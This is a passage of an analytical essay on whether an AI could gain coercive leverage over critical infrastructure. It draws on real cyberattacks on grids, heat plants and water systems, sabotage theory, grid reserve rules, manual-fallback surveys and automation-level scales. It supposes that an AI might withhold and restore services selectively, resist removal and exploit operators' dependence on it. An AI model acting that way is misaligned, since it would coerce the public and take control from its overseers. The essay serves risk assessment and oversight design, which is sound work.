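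In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders reached the controllers of the safety system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Twice that year the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. In an indictment made public in March 2022, US prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute and alleged that the intruders wanted to stop the safety system from working so that they could later cause damage. A count of attacks that stopped production would record Triton as a success, even though the intruders had not wanted the shutdowns and the second one led investigators to the intrusion.

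### Intruders inside, supply unbroken

The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes cyberattacks on 29 December 2025 against more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The attacks came during a spell of snow and low temperatures. The grid operator lost remote control of the wind and solar farms, but the farms kept generating. At the heat plant, security software blocked the attackers' program and heating continued. CERT Polska compared the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy.

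The wind and solar farms had a combined capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, or roughly 5 per cent of Poland's power output, according to ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites*, a summary from Thailand's cyber-security agency. The intruders damaged some of the farms' equipment beyond repair, but no electricity was lost. The 1.2 gigawatts measures the generating capacity of the farms whose equipment the intruders reached, not the size of the disruption.

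The public did not learn until August 2026 that the intruders had hit another Polish plant that day. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 residents, where the attack stopped a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water. The full report, CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, says the attack began at about 7:00 a.m. and caused a short outage of the installation, but no loss of heat or electricity to customers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that staff began recovery at about 7:30, while The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that they began roughly two hours after the attack. Both report that the intruders were still active in the network at the time.

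Some accounts of this plant are wrong. Softprom's *NETSCOUT* (2026), published by a software distributor, reported that the attack had disrupted heat and electricity for 50,000 residents, but the investigators' report contradicts this. A senior Polish minister said the wider attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. That claim is harder to assess. It may be true, but it is a judgement about what might have happened and should be recorded separately from actual disruption.

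American officials describe a similar pattern in less detail. Since at least March 2026, a group they link to Iran has disrupted programmable logic controllers in local government, water and energy organisations. CISA (2026) summarised the results as operational disruption and financial loss. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a fuller text that seven agencies wrote together and updated in July, adds that such losses occurred "in a few cases". The group's changes also left some equipment able to enter unsafe conditions without warning its operators. That is a serious loss of protection, but the agencies report no injuries and don't say how many people lost a service, or for how long. CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* notes that they also haven't specified how many organisations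 the group disrupted. Often the only number available is a measure of access, such as the at least 75 devices compromised in a related campaign that began in November 2023.

The 2021 incident in Oldsmar, Florida, may not have involved an intruder. That February, the county sheriff announced that someone had remotely accessed the town's water treatment plant and raised the setpoint for lye, a caustic chemical used to treat the water, more than a hundredfold. An operator saw the change and reversed it at once. The sheriff said other checks would have caught the problem long before the water reached the town's roughly 15,000 residents. For two years the case was a standard example of an attack on drinking water. In 2023, the former city manager called it a "non-event" and said an employee had probably made the change by mistake. The FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. Oldsmar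 should be listed as a disputed event with no physical effect on the water supply.

### Maschmeyer's trilemma

Maschmeyer wrote his 2021 study to explain why sabotage through computers had achieved so little. Someone who breaks into a control system has to work through equipment that other people designed, and has to do it secretly, because owners who discover an intruder can usually throw them out. The effort this takes limits the operation's speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from starting an operation to producing an effect. Intensity combines how badly the operation hits each target with how many targets it hits. Control covers both the system and the effects the intruder produces through it. An intruder who gains on one of these tends to lose on the other two, and can maximise at most two at once. For example, rushing leaves less time to learn the system, so mistakes become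 more likely, and hitting more targets gives more people a chance to notice.

He judged control by whether the victims found the intrusion early, whether the operation failed to have its intended effect, how long the victims took to undo it, and whether it did unplanned damage. He then compared five Russian operations against Ukraine, including the two power cuts. The other three targeted only computers. One of them, NotPetya, took just six months to develop, but its makers could not contain its spread. He cites evidence that Stuxnet, which was carefully controlled, took five years to develop.

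The table sets the preparation times from his study beside those published for later cases.

| Incident | Preparation | Physical effect | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, 2015 | 19 months | Power cut of up to six hours | Manual switching |
| Kyiv, 2016 | 31 months | Power cut of 75 minutes | Manual switching |
| Lviv, 2024 | About nine months from probable first access | No heating for almost two days | Staff restored the system |
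| Bremanger dam, 2025 | Not published | Extra flow for about four hours | Staff closed the valve |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | 11 days inside the plant | Brief loss of a turbine and water treatment | Staff restored the system |

The later cases mostly fit this pattern. The Polish intruders moved quickly and caused a short interruption that did not affect customers, while those in Lviv seem to have taken months and left people without heating for two days. At the Saudi plant, the intruders targeted the most sensitive equipment and lost control of what it did. The American campaign reached many kinds of organisation but disrupted operations in only a few cases.

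However, the fit depends a good deal on the start date used. The 31 months for Kyiv are counted from the May 2014 emails that began the 2015 operation. Counted from the first power cut, the more ambitious attack took 12 months, less than the simpler 2015 attack. Maschmeyer treats the longer total as evidence that greater intensity takes more time, but the same dates are evidence that a group that has learned one grid can prepare its next attack faster. The 11 days in Poland have a similar problem, because The Record counts them from when the intruders entered the plant, and they had already compromised wind farms by then.

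The control score also depends partly on the defenders. Staff at the Ukrainian distributors knew how to operate their substations by hand and restored power quickly, which counts in the scheme as weak control by the attackers. The same intrusion at a company without such staff would have caused a longer outage and given the attackers a higher score.

Jason Healey (2022), a cyber-conflict researcher at Columbia University, objected that the argument ignored several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) answered that operations of this kind face the trade-off in every strategic setting, because they rely on secretly exploiting someone else's system. The trade-off therefore applies in full to an AI that has to hack its way to the equipment, but much less to one that already has permission to run it. Boden acted in secret, but he had learned the sewage system as part of his job, and he kept up his interference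 for longer than any of the intruders in Ukraine kept the power off. An AI system that a water company has put in charge of its pumps would not need to break in, and would learn how the plant behaves through its ordinary work.

### What Lindsay drew from Stuxnet

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, made a related argument in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). He concluded from Stuxnet that turning access into a working weapon was so complex that attack was harder, and defence more feasible, than people assumed. Such weapons therefore gave strong actors a slight extra advantage over weak ones. Many other writers had taken Stuxnet as proof that software would let weak states and small groups do great damage cheaply and anonymously.

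Lindsay defended this view in an exchange of letters with Lucas Kello, published as *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014). Kello had argued that software was widening the range of harm that states could do to each other short of war. Lindsay replied that the US government had reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, which didn't include the expertise its agencies already had. Iran had also neglected cheap precautions. Even so, the planners spent years preparing and settled for making enrichment less efficient rather than trying to wreck the plant. Lindsay took this as a sign that they were worried about being caught, so the secrecy that made the sabotage possible also limited the damage.

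He also argued that a coercive threat works only if the victim knows about it, but a victim who knows which weakness the attacker plans to use can fix it. Surprise sabotage can help an army that is about to invade, but if the attacker doesn't follow it up, it mostly gives the victim a reason to retaliate. This is a good objection to scenarios in which an AI extorts a government through one hidden flaw. It is weaker when the AI runs the equipment openly, because the owner can't remove the threat by repairing a flaw and would have to replace the operator.

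The record supports Lindsay only on large effects, since weak actors have caused physical disruption but nobody has shown that they can cause it on a large scale. US prosecutors attribute the two Ukrainian power cuts and the Saudi case to people working for the Russian state. The smaller cases involved weaker actors. An aggrieved contractor polluted creeks in Maroochy Shire, little-known hackers opened a Norwegian dam, and Iran has disrupted equipment in the much more powerful United States.

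Lindsay has since changed his reading of Stuxnet, though the new reading does not make such operations look more powerful. *Age of Deception* (Lindsay, 2025) treats Stuxnet as secret statecraft, an old practice of organised deception. He argues that the success of secret statecraft depends more on political context than on sophisticated technology. On this account, Stuxnet mattered more because it helped to dissuade Israel from starting a war and encouraged Iran to negotiate than because of the number of centrifuges it broke.

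### Which limits AI could loosen

Lindsay also expects that AI will not change the pattern, arguing that technology did not create it. In *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, a review of the book, Healey (2026) doubts that four case studies of elite intelligence work can support such a broad claim. Most intruders try the same weakness on thousands of victims and break in wherever it works. Healey cites figures showing that the average time between the first report of a software flaw and its first use by attackers fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 2.6 days in 2026. Over roughly the same period, the time organisations took to install a fix fell only from 252 days to 243.

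Those figures describe software in general and don't show whether an intruder who gets in can stop a turbine. The best evidence on that question is how the intruders in Ukraine spent their time. By Maschmeyer's account, they took about five months to get from office computers to the control systems and another 14 months to learn how to operate them, so most of the preparation was study. A general-purpose AI that can read engineering manuals and plant records could plausibly do much of that study faster, and could pass what it learned to every copy of itself. The error that prevented damage to Kyiv's equipment in 2016 was the kind of slip that AI systems are good at catching.

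An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that American military operations of this sort take weeks or months because of how the force is organised, not because the technology requires it. An AI acting on its own account would have no chain of command to wait for. It might also care less than a government about retaliation, which would remove one reason for the restraint that Lindsay saw in Stuxnet. It would still risk discovery, though, and working faster on more sites would give more people a chance to notice it.

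Other limits come from the equipment, and more intelligence doesn't remove them. The Norwegian valve could pass only a limited amount of water. Wind farms in Poland kept turning without instructions from the grid operator. The safety controllers in Saudi Arabia shut the plant down when they detected a fault, regardless of who had caused it. Most of the centrifuges at Natanz survived, although 1,000 were lost. A capable AI could understand such limits better than a human intruder and waste less effort on them, but it would need different equipment, or much more of it, to get a larger effect.

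Part of the learning is also slow. Maschmeyer points out that systems may respond unexpectedly to manipulation because an outsider never fully understands them. Some of that understanding comes only from watching a plant through events such as a cold week or a pump failure, which an outsider has to wait for. A good simulation would shorten the wait, but nobody has measured by how much. An AI that already operates the plant would not have to wait.

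The limit on disruption that AI may weaken most is defenders' ability to end it quickly. In the two Ukrainian power cuts, at the Norwegian dam and at the smaller Polish heat plant, people who knew the equipment ended the disruption within hours. This kind of recovery depends on crews who are still employed, close to the site and in practice. If crews fall out of practice once an AI runs the substations, a six-hour outage could last several days, even if attackers become no more capable. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), Robert M. Lee, who runs Dragos, advises companies to list what they depend on AI for and to keep the ability to operate without it.

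### From a controller to an intended effect

Investigators of the Polish attacks published both how many energy sites the intruders hit and what happened at them, which is rare. Of more than 30 wind and solar farms and two heat plants, only one heat plant had its production process interrupted, and no site failed to supply its customers. The outcomes are not independent, since one set of intruders hit every site on the same day, and the large plant might have failed to supply half a million people if it had used a different security product. Still, an estimate of the damage based on the list of sites would have been far too high.

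The attacks also had different effects from those intended. The intruders at the Saudi plant wanted to disable its safety system but caused two safe shutdowns instead, and those in Kyiv caused a blackout but not the lasting damage their software could have done. Reaching a controller is evidently much easier than making a plant do a particular thing for a set length of time. The second ability matters more for an AI takeover, because an AI that wanted to coerce people or keep control of a plant would need to produce a chosen effect and sustain it.

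The apparent gap between access and disruption depends on which incidents become public. Intrusions with no physical effect often stay private. According to Maschmeyer, all the Ukrainian distributors had found signs of the intruders months before the 2015 power cut, but none reported or acted on them. If the power had stayed on, outsiders might never have heard of the case. Because the public record misses cases like this, it makes access look more likely to cause physical disruption than it is.

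Attacks that cause physical disruption can also go unrecognised when people mistake the effects for ordinary breakdowns. Staff at the smaller Polish heat plant were doing maintenance when the turbine stopped, so they blamed a contractor and reported the outage only for information. According to The Record, CERT Polska followed up this low-priority report because its date matched the other attacks, and could reconstruct events only because one router had kept its logs. If the turbine had stopped on another day, the outage would probably have been recorded as a contractor's error. Lee says that too many industrial companies cannot determine whether a failure came from an attack, a malfunction or a mistake, and he expects AI in the control loop to make this harder.

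Nobody knows which kind of missing case is more common, so the record cannot show how often access leads to disruption. CERT Polska wants companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks, which goes beyond what European law requires. If an AI system moved a valve in pursuit of its own goals, the first person to notice would probably record it as a fault, so these reports would also be the most likely place to find such a case.

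## How large and lasting an effect must be to give leverage

An AI has physical leverage when it controls physical effects large and lasting enough to let it coerce people or resist removal. An effect such as a stopped pump does not by itself give an AI power over anyone. Leverage depends on the effects' scale, duration and selectivity (whether the AI can withhold and restore a service at will), and on the AI's resistance to removal.

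### Four properties

Scale is the amount of a service that an AI could affect and the number of people who depend on that service. Megawatts, litres and households are better measures of scale than a count of machines, because one pump may supply a hospital and another a golf course.

Duration is the time until people have the service back, and its effect depends on how long their reserves last. If a town's tank holds a day's water, a six-hour stoppage doesn't interrupt its supply, but a three-day stoppage leaves it without water for two days. Grids store little electricity, so customers notice a power cut at once, but a petrol station can sell from its own tanks for a while after deliveries stop.

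An AI often gains less leverage by destroying equipment than by controlling it and leaving it intact. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that every coercive threat needs an assurance that giving in will end the harm. Selective control makes that assurance believable. An AI that has burned out a water pump's motor can't offer to end the long outage it caused, so it can only threaten to break something else. An AI that holds the pump off can restore the water within minutes of getting what it wants. It can also keep water flowing to its own data centre and to people who cooperate.

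Resistance to removal is the time, money and harm involved in taking back control from an AI. It is separate from the length of any outage. An outage could last three days after engineers removed the AI in the first hour, while an AI that had run a pump for ten years without an outage could be very hard to replace. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts catastrophic losses of control by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The same approach works for a single plant if lower grades are added for control that staff could take back in an afternoon or a month.

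Adding up scores for the four properties would be misleading, because a high score on one may not make up for a low score on another. A brief national blackout would score very high on scale, but the AI would have no leverage left if it could not choose who lost power or when the power returned, and engineers then locked it out.

### The losses that grid planners prepare for

Electricity is a good place to look for a yardstick of scale, because grid operators have to decide in advance how large a loss their system should survive. Their basic rule is the N-1 criterion, which European Union law defines as the rule that after a failure on the operator's list of contingencies, the equipment still running must cope without breaching its safety limits. If two lines feed a city, for example, neither can normally run full, because each may have to take over the other's load. Operators check this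 by simulating the listed failures.

The law also defines worse cases. An "exceptional contingency" is several simultaneous failures with a common cause, and an "out-of-range contingency" includes several simultaneous failures without one. A single AI system, or one maker's software for a fleet of solar inverters, could be a common cause. An analyst should therefore ask how much equipment depends on each controller, as well as how large each machine is.

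Grid planners size their fastest reserves against a reference incident, the largest sudden imbalance between supply and demand that they plan for. ENTSO-E's *System Defence Plan* (2022), from the association of European grid operators, puts it at 3,000 megawatts (MW) of lost generation for continental Europe, roughly the output of two of the largest nuclear reactors. If the grid's frequency strays from its normal 50 hertz by 0.2 hertz or more, the reserves must automatically deliver half their power within 15 seconds and all of it within 30.

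The figure is now only part of the rule. According to ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves*, operators now size these reserves by a probabilistic method that regulators approved in January 2025. The figure is still convenient for comparing the sizes of losses. The 202.9 MW that intruders cut off near Kyiv in 2016 was about 7 per cent of it. But it does not separate safe losses from dangerous ones, since the effect of a loss also depends on where it happens, how fast it happens, and what state the grid is in.

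Under European law, no single unit may provide more than 5 per cent of the fast reserves required for continental Europe, which limits dependence on any one machine. The limit applies to equipment at one connection point, not to software that may instruct equipment at many. A regulator who wanted to limit AI leverage could apply a similar limit to controllers.

### How a failure spreads

In a cascading failure, the loss of one part strains others, which then fail too. On 14 August 2003 a software fault silenced the control-room alarms at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. That afternoon several of its power lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected, and each loss pushed more current on to the remaining lines. Without alarms, the operators did not realise how serious the situation was. When another major line disconnected shortly after 4 p.m., the failure spread across the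 north-eastern United States and Ontario in about seven minutes. More than 500 generating units shut down. A joint American and Canadian task force found no evidence of malicious action.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 spread even faster. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes how voltage rose in Spain until generators began to disconnect. Some of these had been helping to hold the voltage down, so their loss pushed it higher and more generators disconnected. The peninsula's grid separated from France and Morocco 24 seconds after the first of three large losses of generation. Automatic schemes that cut off customers to rebalance the grid operated, but they could not stop a failure caused by excess voltage. The panel found no single root cause.

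Digital Substation, a trade website, puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, more than ten times the reference incident. Yet ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports no significant disturbance elsewhere in Europe, apart from a brief one in south-west France. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage report says* reports that Damian Cortinas, ENTSO-E's board chair, said nothing in the findings indicated a cyber-attack.

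A list of the equipment an AI controls could badly understate the damage that might follow if the AI misused it, because failures can cascade through the grid. But cascades are poorly suited to coercion. Their size depends on the condition of the grid and on thousands of automatic reactions, so whoever started one could not count on it stopping at a chosen border or sparing a chosen data centre.

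Failures can also spread from office computers to physical work without anyone sending a command to a machine. In June 2017 NotPetya, Russian malware that its makers could not contain, infected the Danish shipping company Maersk. Maersk's ships could still sail, but some of its port terminals lost the records they needed to match containers with ships and lorries. Staff used paper and telephones while the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said people had handled about 80 per cent of the usual volume by hand.

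In May 2021, extortionists encrypted some of the office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from the Gulf Coast to the eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline because it feared that the attackers might reach the controls. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran out. An analyst who looked only at the extortionists' control over valves and pumps would not have predicted the shortage.

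The table compares the four failures. Its last column covers selectivity, which news reports of an outage seldom mention.

| Failure | Size | Time to recover | Who could restore the service at will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | About 50 million people | Up to four days in parts of the United States; rolling cuts in Ontario for longer | Nobody |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | All mainland demand | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain | Nobody |
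| Maersk, 2017 | About a fifth of its volume | Ten days to rebuild its computers | Nobody; NotPetya displayed a ransom demand but was not built to give files back |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | A pipeline carrying about 45 per cent of the East Coast's fuel | Five days until restart | The company, not the extortionists |

The Colonial Pipeline case fits the definition awkwardly, because the extortionists coerced the company without ever controlling the pipeline. Colonial paid about $4.4 million for a tool to unlock its files. The extortionists' leverage came from locking those files and from the company's uncertainty about what else they might have access to. But the payment was small for a company of that size, and it ended the extortion. A government asked to give up authority permanently would have far more reason to refuse and endure the shortage. How much leverage an AI needs depends on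 what it demands, so no single number of megawatts or days can mark the point at which its control becomes dangerous.

### Running a plant without its software

Manual fallback, the ability of people to run equipment without its usual control software, reduces leverage. It shortens outages, as it did after the Ukrainian power cuts, and makes an AI controller easier to remove. If an owner knows that staff can run the waterworks by hand for a month, they can switch off a suspect controller with only minor disruption.

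The most prominent recent figure on manual fallback comes from a survey in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an American industry group, cites the survey, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). The coalition's report drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and called for resilience to become a central aim of US policy on AI security.

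That number comes from the SANS Institute's ninth annual survey of industrial security, not from the roundtables. SANS, a company that sells security training, presented the survey a week earlier (SANS, 2026). *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could keep up safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Fifteen per cent said they were fully capable, 34 per cent said they were partially capable, and 40 per cent did not know, which leaves 11 per cent for all other answers.

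The share of plants that would stop could be well below 85 per cent, because the fully capable share would be 55 per cent if every respondent who didn't know worked at a capable plant. The percentages are also shares of respondents, not of plants or output, so a large refinery and a village waterworks could carry the same weight. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) describes the respondents as industrial security professionals, who may know less about running a process by hand than its operators do. Seven security vendors sponsored the survey, and several of them sell monitoring tools, so they benefit from alarming results.

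Still, the many "don't know" answers are informative, because security staff would presumably know if their site regularly practised manual operation. In a separate SANS survey of senior executives, all who answered expected production to continue if their office IT were fully compromised, 38 per cent of them indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62 per cent for a time on manual controls. This doesn't contradict the first result, because losing the office network is a milder problem than losing central control. SANS also did not disclose how many executives replied. Only 14 per cent of the executives reported routine technical testing, and Jason Christopher, who wrote the survey, warned against treating untested assumptions as capabilities.

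The survey also cannot show whether manual fallback is getting worse. In 2023, SANS found that 56 per cent of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running their engineering systems in a reduced or manual capacity. This figure is not comparable with the survey's 15 per cent, because full production for two days is a much higher standard than a plan for reduced running.

Two days may also be too short a test. Hinton reports that 31 per cent of respondents' incidents involving ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) kept a facility or system down for eight to 30 days, and 11 per cent for one to three months. A crew working double shifts might manage a weekend but be too exhausted to continue in the second week. Many sites also depend on very few people. Losing one or two key individuals would delay the response or put it at severe risk, according to 68 per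 cent of respondents.

People can restart a grid over several hours, but they cannot replace automatic controls that act within seconds. During the Iberian blackout, Spanish operators had reserve equipment that could have helped lower the voltage, but it needed manual switching and they could not connect it in time. A system with such fast controls therefore needs simpler automatic equipment that works without the AI, as well as people who know how to restart the rest of the system.

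Manual operation may also provide less than normal service. Colonial ran one of its lines by hand for a limited period while it still had fuel to move. A year later, the federal pipeline regulator proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million, alleging among other things that poor preparation for a manual restart had added to the disruption. It would therefore be useful to record, for each plant, what share of normal output staff can maintain by hand, for how long, and when they last demonstrated this.

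### Three hard cases

#### A large system that crews restore within hours

Suppose an AI blacks out a region of ten million people, and crews disconnect the AI and restore power by the evening. People may die when medical equipment fails or traffic lights go dark, but the AI has lost its access and can no longer use it to bargain. The Portugal News (2026) reports that experts described the restoration of power in Spain and Portugal as rapid. An AI facing crews that quick would have little time to negotiate.

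Even a short blackout can give an AI leverage if crews restore power without finding the cause, because the government would know that the AI could cause another the following week. So a record of short outages is reassuring only if investigators can explain how each one ended and why it can't happen again. The panel that investigated the Iberian blackout took almost eleven months to publish its final explanation, even though nobody was trying to mislead it.

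#### A small system that nobody can run by hand

An AI that ran the waterworks of a village of 800 people could have a great deal of leverage over the village but would have almost none over the country. If the last operator who understood the valves had retired and the manuals described equipment replaced years ago, the AI could cut off one street, restore it, and keep engineers from finding the cause for weeks. But the government could send water tankers for as long as it took to install a new controller.

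An assessment needs to specify whom the leverage is over. Small systems that share a vendor or model can matter nationally, because there might not be enough tankers or engineers to respond if hundreds of them failed at once. A modest system can also supply something that many larger ones need. Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026), from a company that sells industrial security products, reports that the loss of one software system from the supplier Collins Aerospace led to weeks of cancelled and delayed flights in 2025. Any measure of a system's scale therefore has to count the people who depend on it indirectly.

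#### A service so useful that nobody dares switch off its controller

A water company may hand over authority to an AI so gradually, and with such good results, that its staff can no longer run the plant without it. The AI never threatens anyone or causes an outage, so a test that counted only disruption would detect no leverage.

Gruetzemacher classifies this kind of overdependence as an accidental loss of control, in which people have lost skills or control of infrastructure, or cannot collectively decide to shut the AI down. In the most serious emergencies, the proposed response includes shutting down power and production even if this causes catastrophic harm. Gruetzemacher argues that officials would be more willing to order such a shutdown if they knew the harm would be manageable. By that reasoning, stocks of food and medicine reduce an AI's leverage even though they don't affect its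 access to machines.

An AI system's leverage depends on whether people rely on that particular controller or only on the service it helps to provide. People don't dare switch off the electricity grid, but this doesn't give its transformers power over them. If a water company could move to another controller over a weekend without interrupting supply, the AI would have little leverage, even though the water is vital.

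Switching vendors is slow even for conventional equipment. In the SANS survey, 42 per cent of respondents said that changing their main automation vendor would take one to three years, 28 per cent said three to five years, and 6 per cent said it would be impossible without rebuilding the facility. Fifty-eight per cent expected to shut down or become unable to operate within a year if the vendor vanished tomorrow. A human vendor that abuses this dependence has to answer to courts and customers, and its staff can refuse to take part. An AI controller might not face the same pressures, particularly if the courts and the vendor also relied on it.

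Owners could measure this dependence by switching the AI off for a planned period while keeping the plant running. If an owner refuses because the risk to customers is too great, an assessor should record high resistance to removal, even if the AI has done nothing wrong.

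## How much authority AI systems are given over equipment

A water company that installs an AI in its control room has to decide what the AI may do without human approval. It could let the AI suggest a target level for the tank, or let it change the level and report afterwards. Engineers have graded choices like this since the 1970s, and their scales offer a way to compare the authority of AI systems across plants. The scales grade only the control an owner has formally permitted, so finding out who decides in practice requires other evidence.

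### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Murky water and slow communications made it hard for a person at the surface to steer every movement, so leaving some of the work to a computer made sense. They described a scale of ten ways to divide a job between a person and a computer.

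| Level | Division of the work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing the computer an instruction to carry out |
| 2 | The computer works out the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
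| 6 | The computer selects an action and leaves the person time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report |

The most important boundary for measuring AI control is between levels 5 and 6. If the operator is asleep or busy, the AI's choice goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5. From level 7 to level 9, the AI's power over the pump hardly changes, but the operator learns less about how the AI uses that power and so has fewer chances to correct the AI.

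### Four functions

The ten levels mostly describe how somebody chooses an action. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. In the waterworks, the depth sensor acquires information, a demand forecast analyses it, somebody chooses 4.5 metres, and the pump's controller carries out the choice.

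Separating the functions shows a kind of influence that the ten levels don't capture. Suppose the operator makes every decision, but an AI forecasts demand and picks which five of a hundred alarms appear on the screen. The AI has no authority over the pump, but the operator's decisions are based on its forecast and the alarms it selected. An assessor who graded only how decisions are made and carried out would record no AI control.

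Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to judge each degree of automation first by how it affects the people involved. Automation can reduce their workload, but can also leave them less aware of what the plant is doing, too trusting of the machine and out of practice. They wanted designers to consider next how reliable the automation is and how harmful a wrong action would be.

### The nuclear regulator's scale

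The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a shorter scale in May 2023. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* has five levels, which the agency calls notional:

- Level 0 has no AI.
- At level 1, AI helps with optimisation or guidance that doesn't affect the plant's safety, security or control.
- At level 2, AI makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets the recommendations and carries them out.
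- At level 3, AI decides and acts under human oversight.
- At level 4, it does so without relying on human intervention or oversight.

The table compares the three schemes using one example, choosing a tank level for a hot afternoon. In every row, an AI collects the readings and forecasts demand, so it fully performs the first two functions. The NRC wrote its scale for nuclear sites, so the last column applies it by analogy.

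| How the new level reaches the pump | Sheridan and Verplank | Choosing and acting | NRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI recommends 4.5 metres and the operator types it in | 4 | The person does both | 2 |
| The AI sends 4.5 metres if the operator clicks "accept" | 5 | The person approves; the AI acts | Probably 2 |
| The AI sends 4.5 metres after ten minutes unless the operator cancels | 6 | The AI does both, subject to a veto | 3 |
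| The AI sends 4.5 metres at once and alerts the operator | 7 | The AI does both | 3 with a supervisor, 4 without |

The NRC's scale is coarser, but it distinguishes AI from ordinary machinery. A float switch that cuts the pump's motor needs nobody's approval, so the 1978 scale would place it near the top. The NRC calls the switch automation because it follows a rule someone wrote in advance. In what the NRC calls an autonomous system, training on data determines when the system acts and what it does.

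None of the three schemes grades the equipment itself, so level 7 control of a decorative fountain would score higher than level 5 control of a city's water supply. In September 2024, the NRC and its Canadian and British counterparts published a paper of principles that, according to NRC slides, sorts uses of AI by how much a failure would matter as well as by autonomy. Much of the detail is unsettled, partly because older rules assume that people are present. For example, nuclear guidance describes how to keep a control room's air safe to breathe. NEI Magazine reports that regulators could refocus this guidance on protecting equipment if AI ran a plant alone. The NRC was still discussing regulatory and technical questions about AI at a public workshop in September 2026.

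Newer schemes also use the same words for different arrangements. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the AI agents that companies build for themselves, describes autonomy by the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only watch. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) applies the label "human-in-the-loop" to a level at which analysts step in only in exceptional cases, though many readers would take it to mean that a person approves each action. An inspector therefore needs to ask whether the AI waits for a person's answer before acting, regardless of how the scheme labels it.

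Levels of autonomy are useful for recording whether a system waits for approval, which an inspector can test. However, *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) cites a 2013 argument that discrete levels are meaningless at best and dangerous at worst. This is a fair warning against treating level 6 as twice level 3 or averaging the levels of different plants.

### What the nine agencies ask for

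CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued jointly with other cyber-security agencies in December, sets out four principles rather than a scale. Under the first three, owners should understand AI and train their staff in it, consider whether AI suits the job or an established tool would do, and set up governance and testing. The title of the fourth refers to "safety and security practices" in the introduction but "oversight and failsafe practices" in the body, where the detailed advice covers oversight and what happens when the AI fails.

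The agencies warn against letting language models make safety decisions because a model can invent a plausible but false reading or explanation. They define safety as physical safety, so the warning might not cover a language model that sets a tank's level to save money, provided that no level it could choose would flood a street or burst a pipe. Their other advice, that owners should limit AI's active control of operational technology (OT) without a human in the loop, does cover that case. The word "limit" allows exceptions, and the agencies don't say how many are acceptable.

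Their demands for oversight would produce much of the evidence needed to measure AI control. Owners should list every AI component and everything that relies on one, and log each component's inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. An investigator could then tell whether a person or an AI had changed the tank's level, even though either change might otherwise appear under the control room's shared account.

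The agencies also want owners to make sure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual operation, to set the thresholds at which it does so, and to have plans for bypassing or replacing the AI. Conventional automation is essential where people are too slow to respond, as operators were in the 2025 Iberian blackout.

The guidance is voluntary, so it isn't evidence of what owners do. The agencies also concede that AI decisions can be hard to trace or explain, which complicates audits. They concede too that existing technical standards for AI mostly concern office computing.

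### When approval is only formal

When an AI system in a control room runs a pump, a human operator is supposed to control the AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety engineering in which control means keeping a system within set limits. To keep an AI within limits, an operator has to learn what it is doing, understand it well enough to spot a mistake, and act in time. An operator who can do none of these things has only formal authority over the AI, even with an override button.

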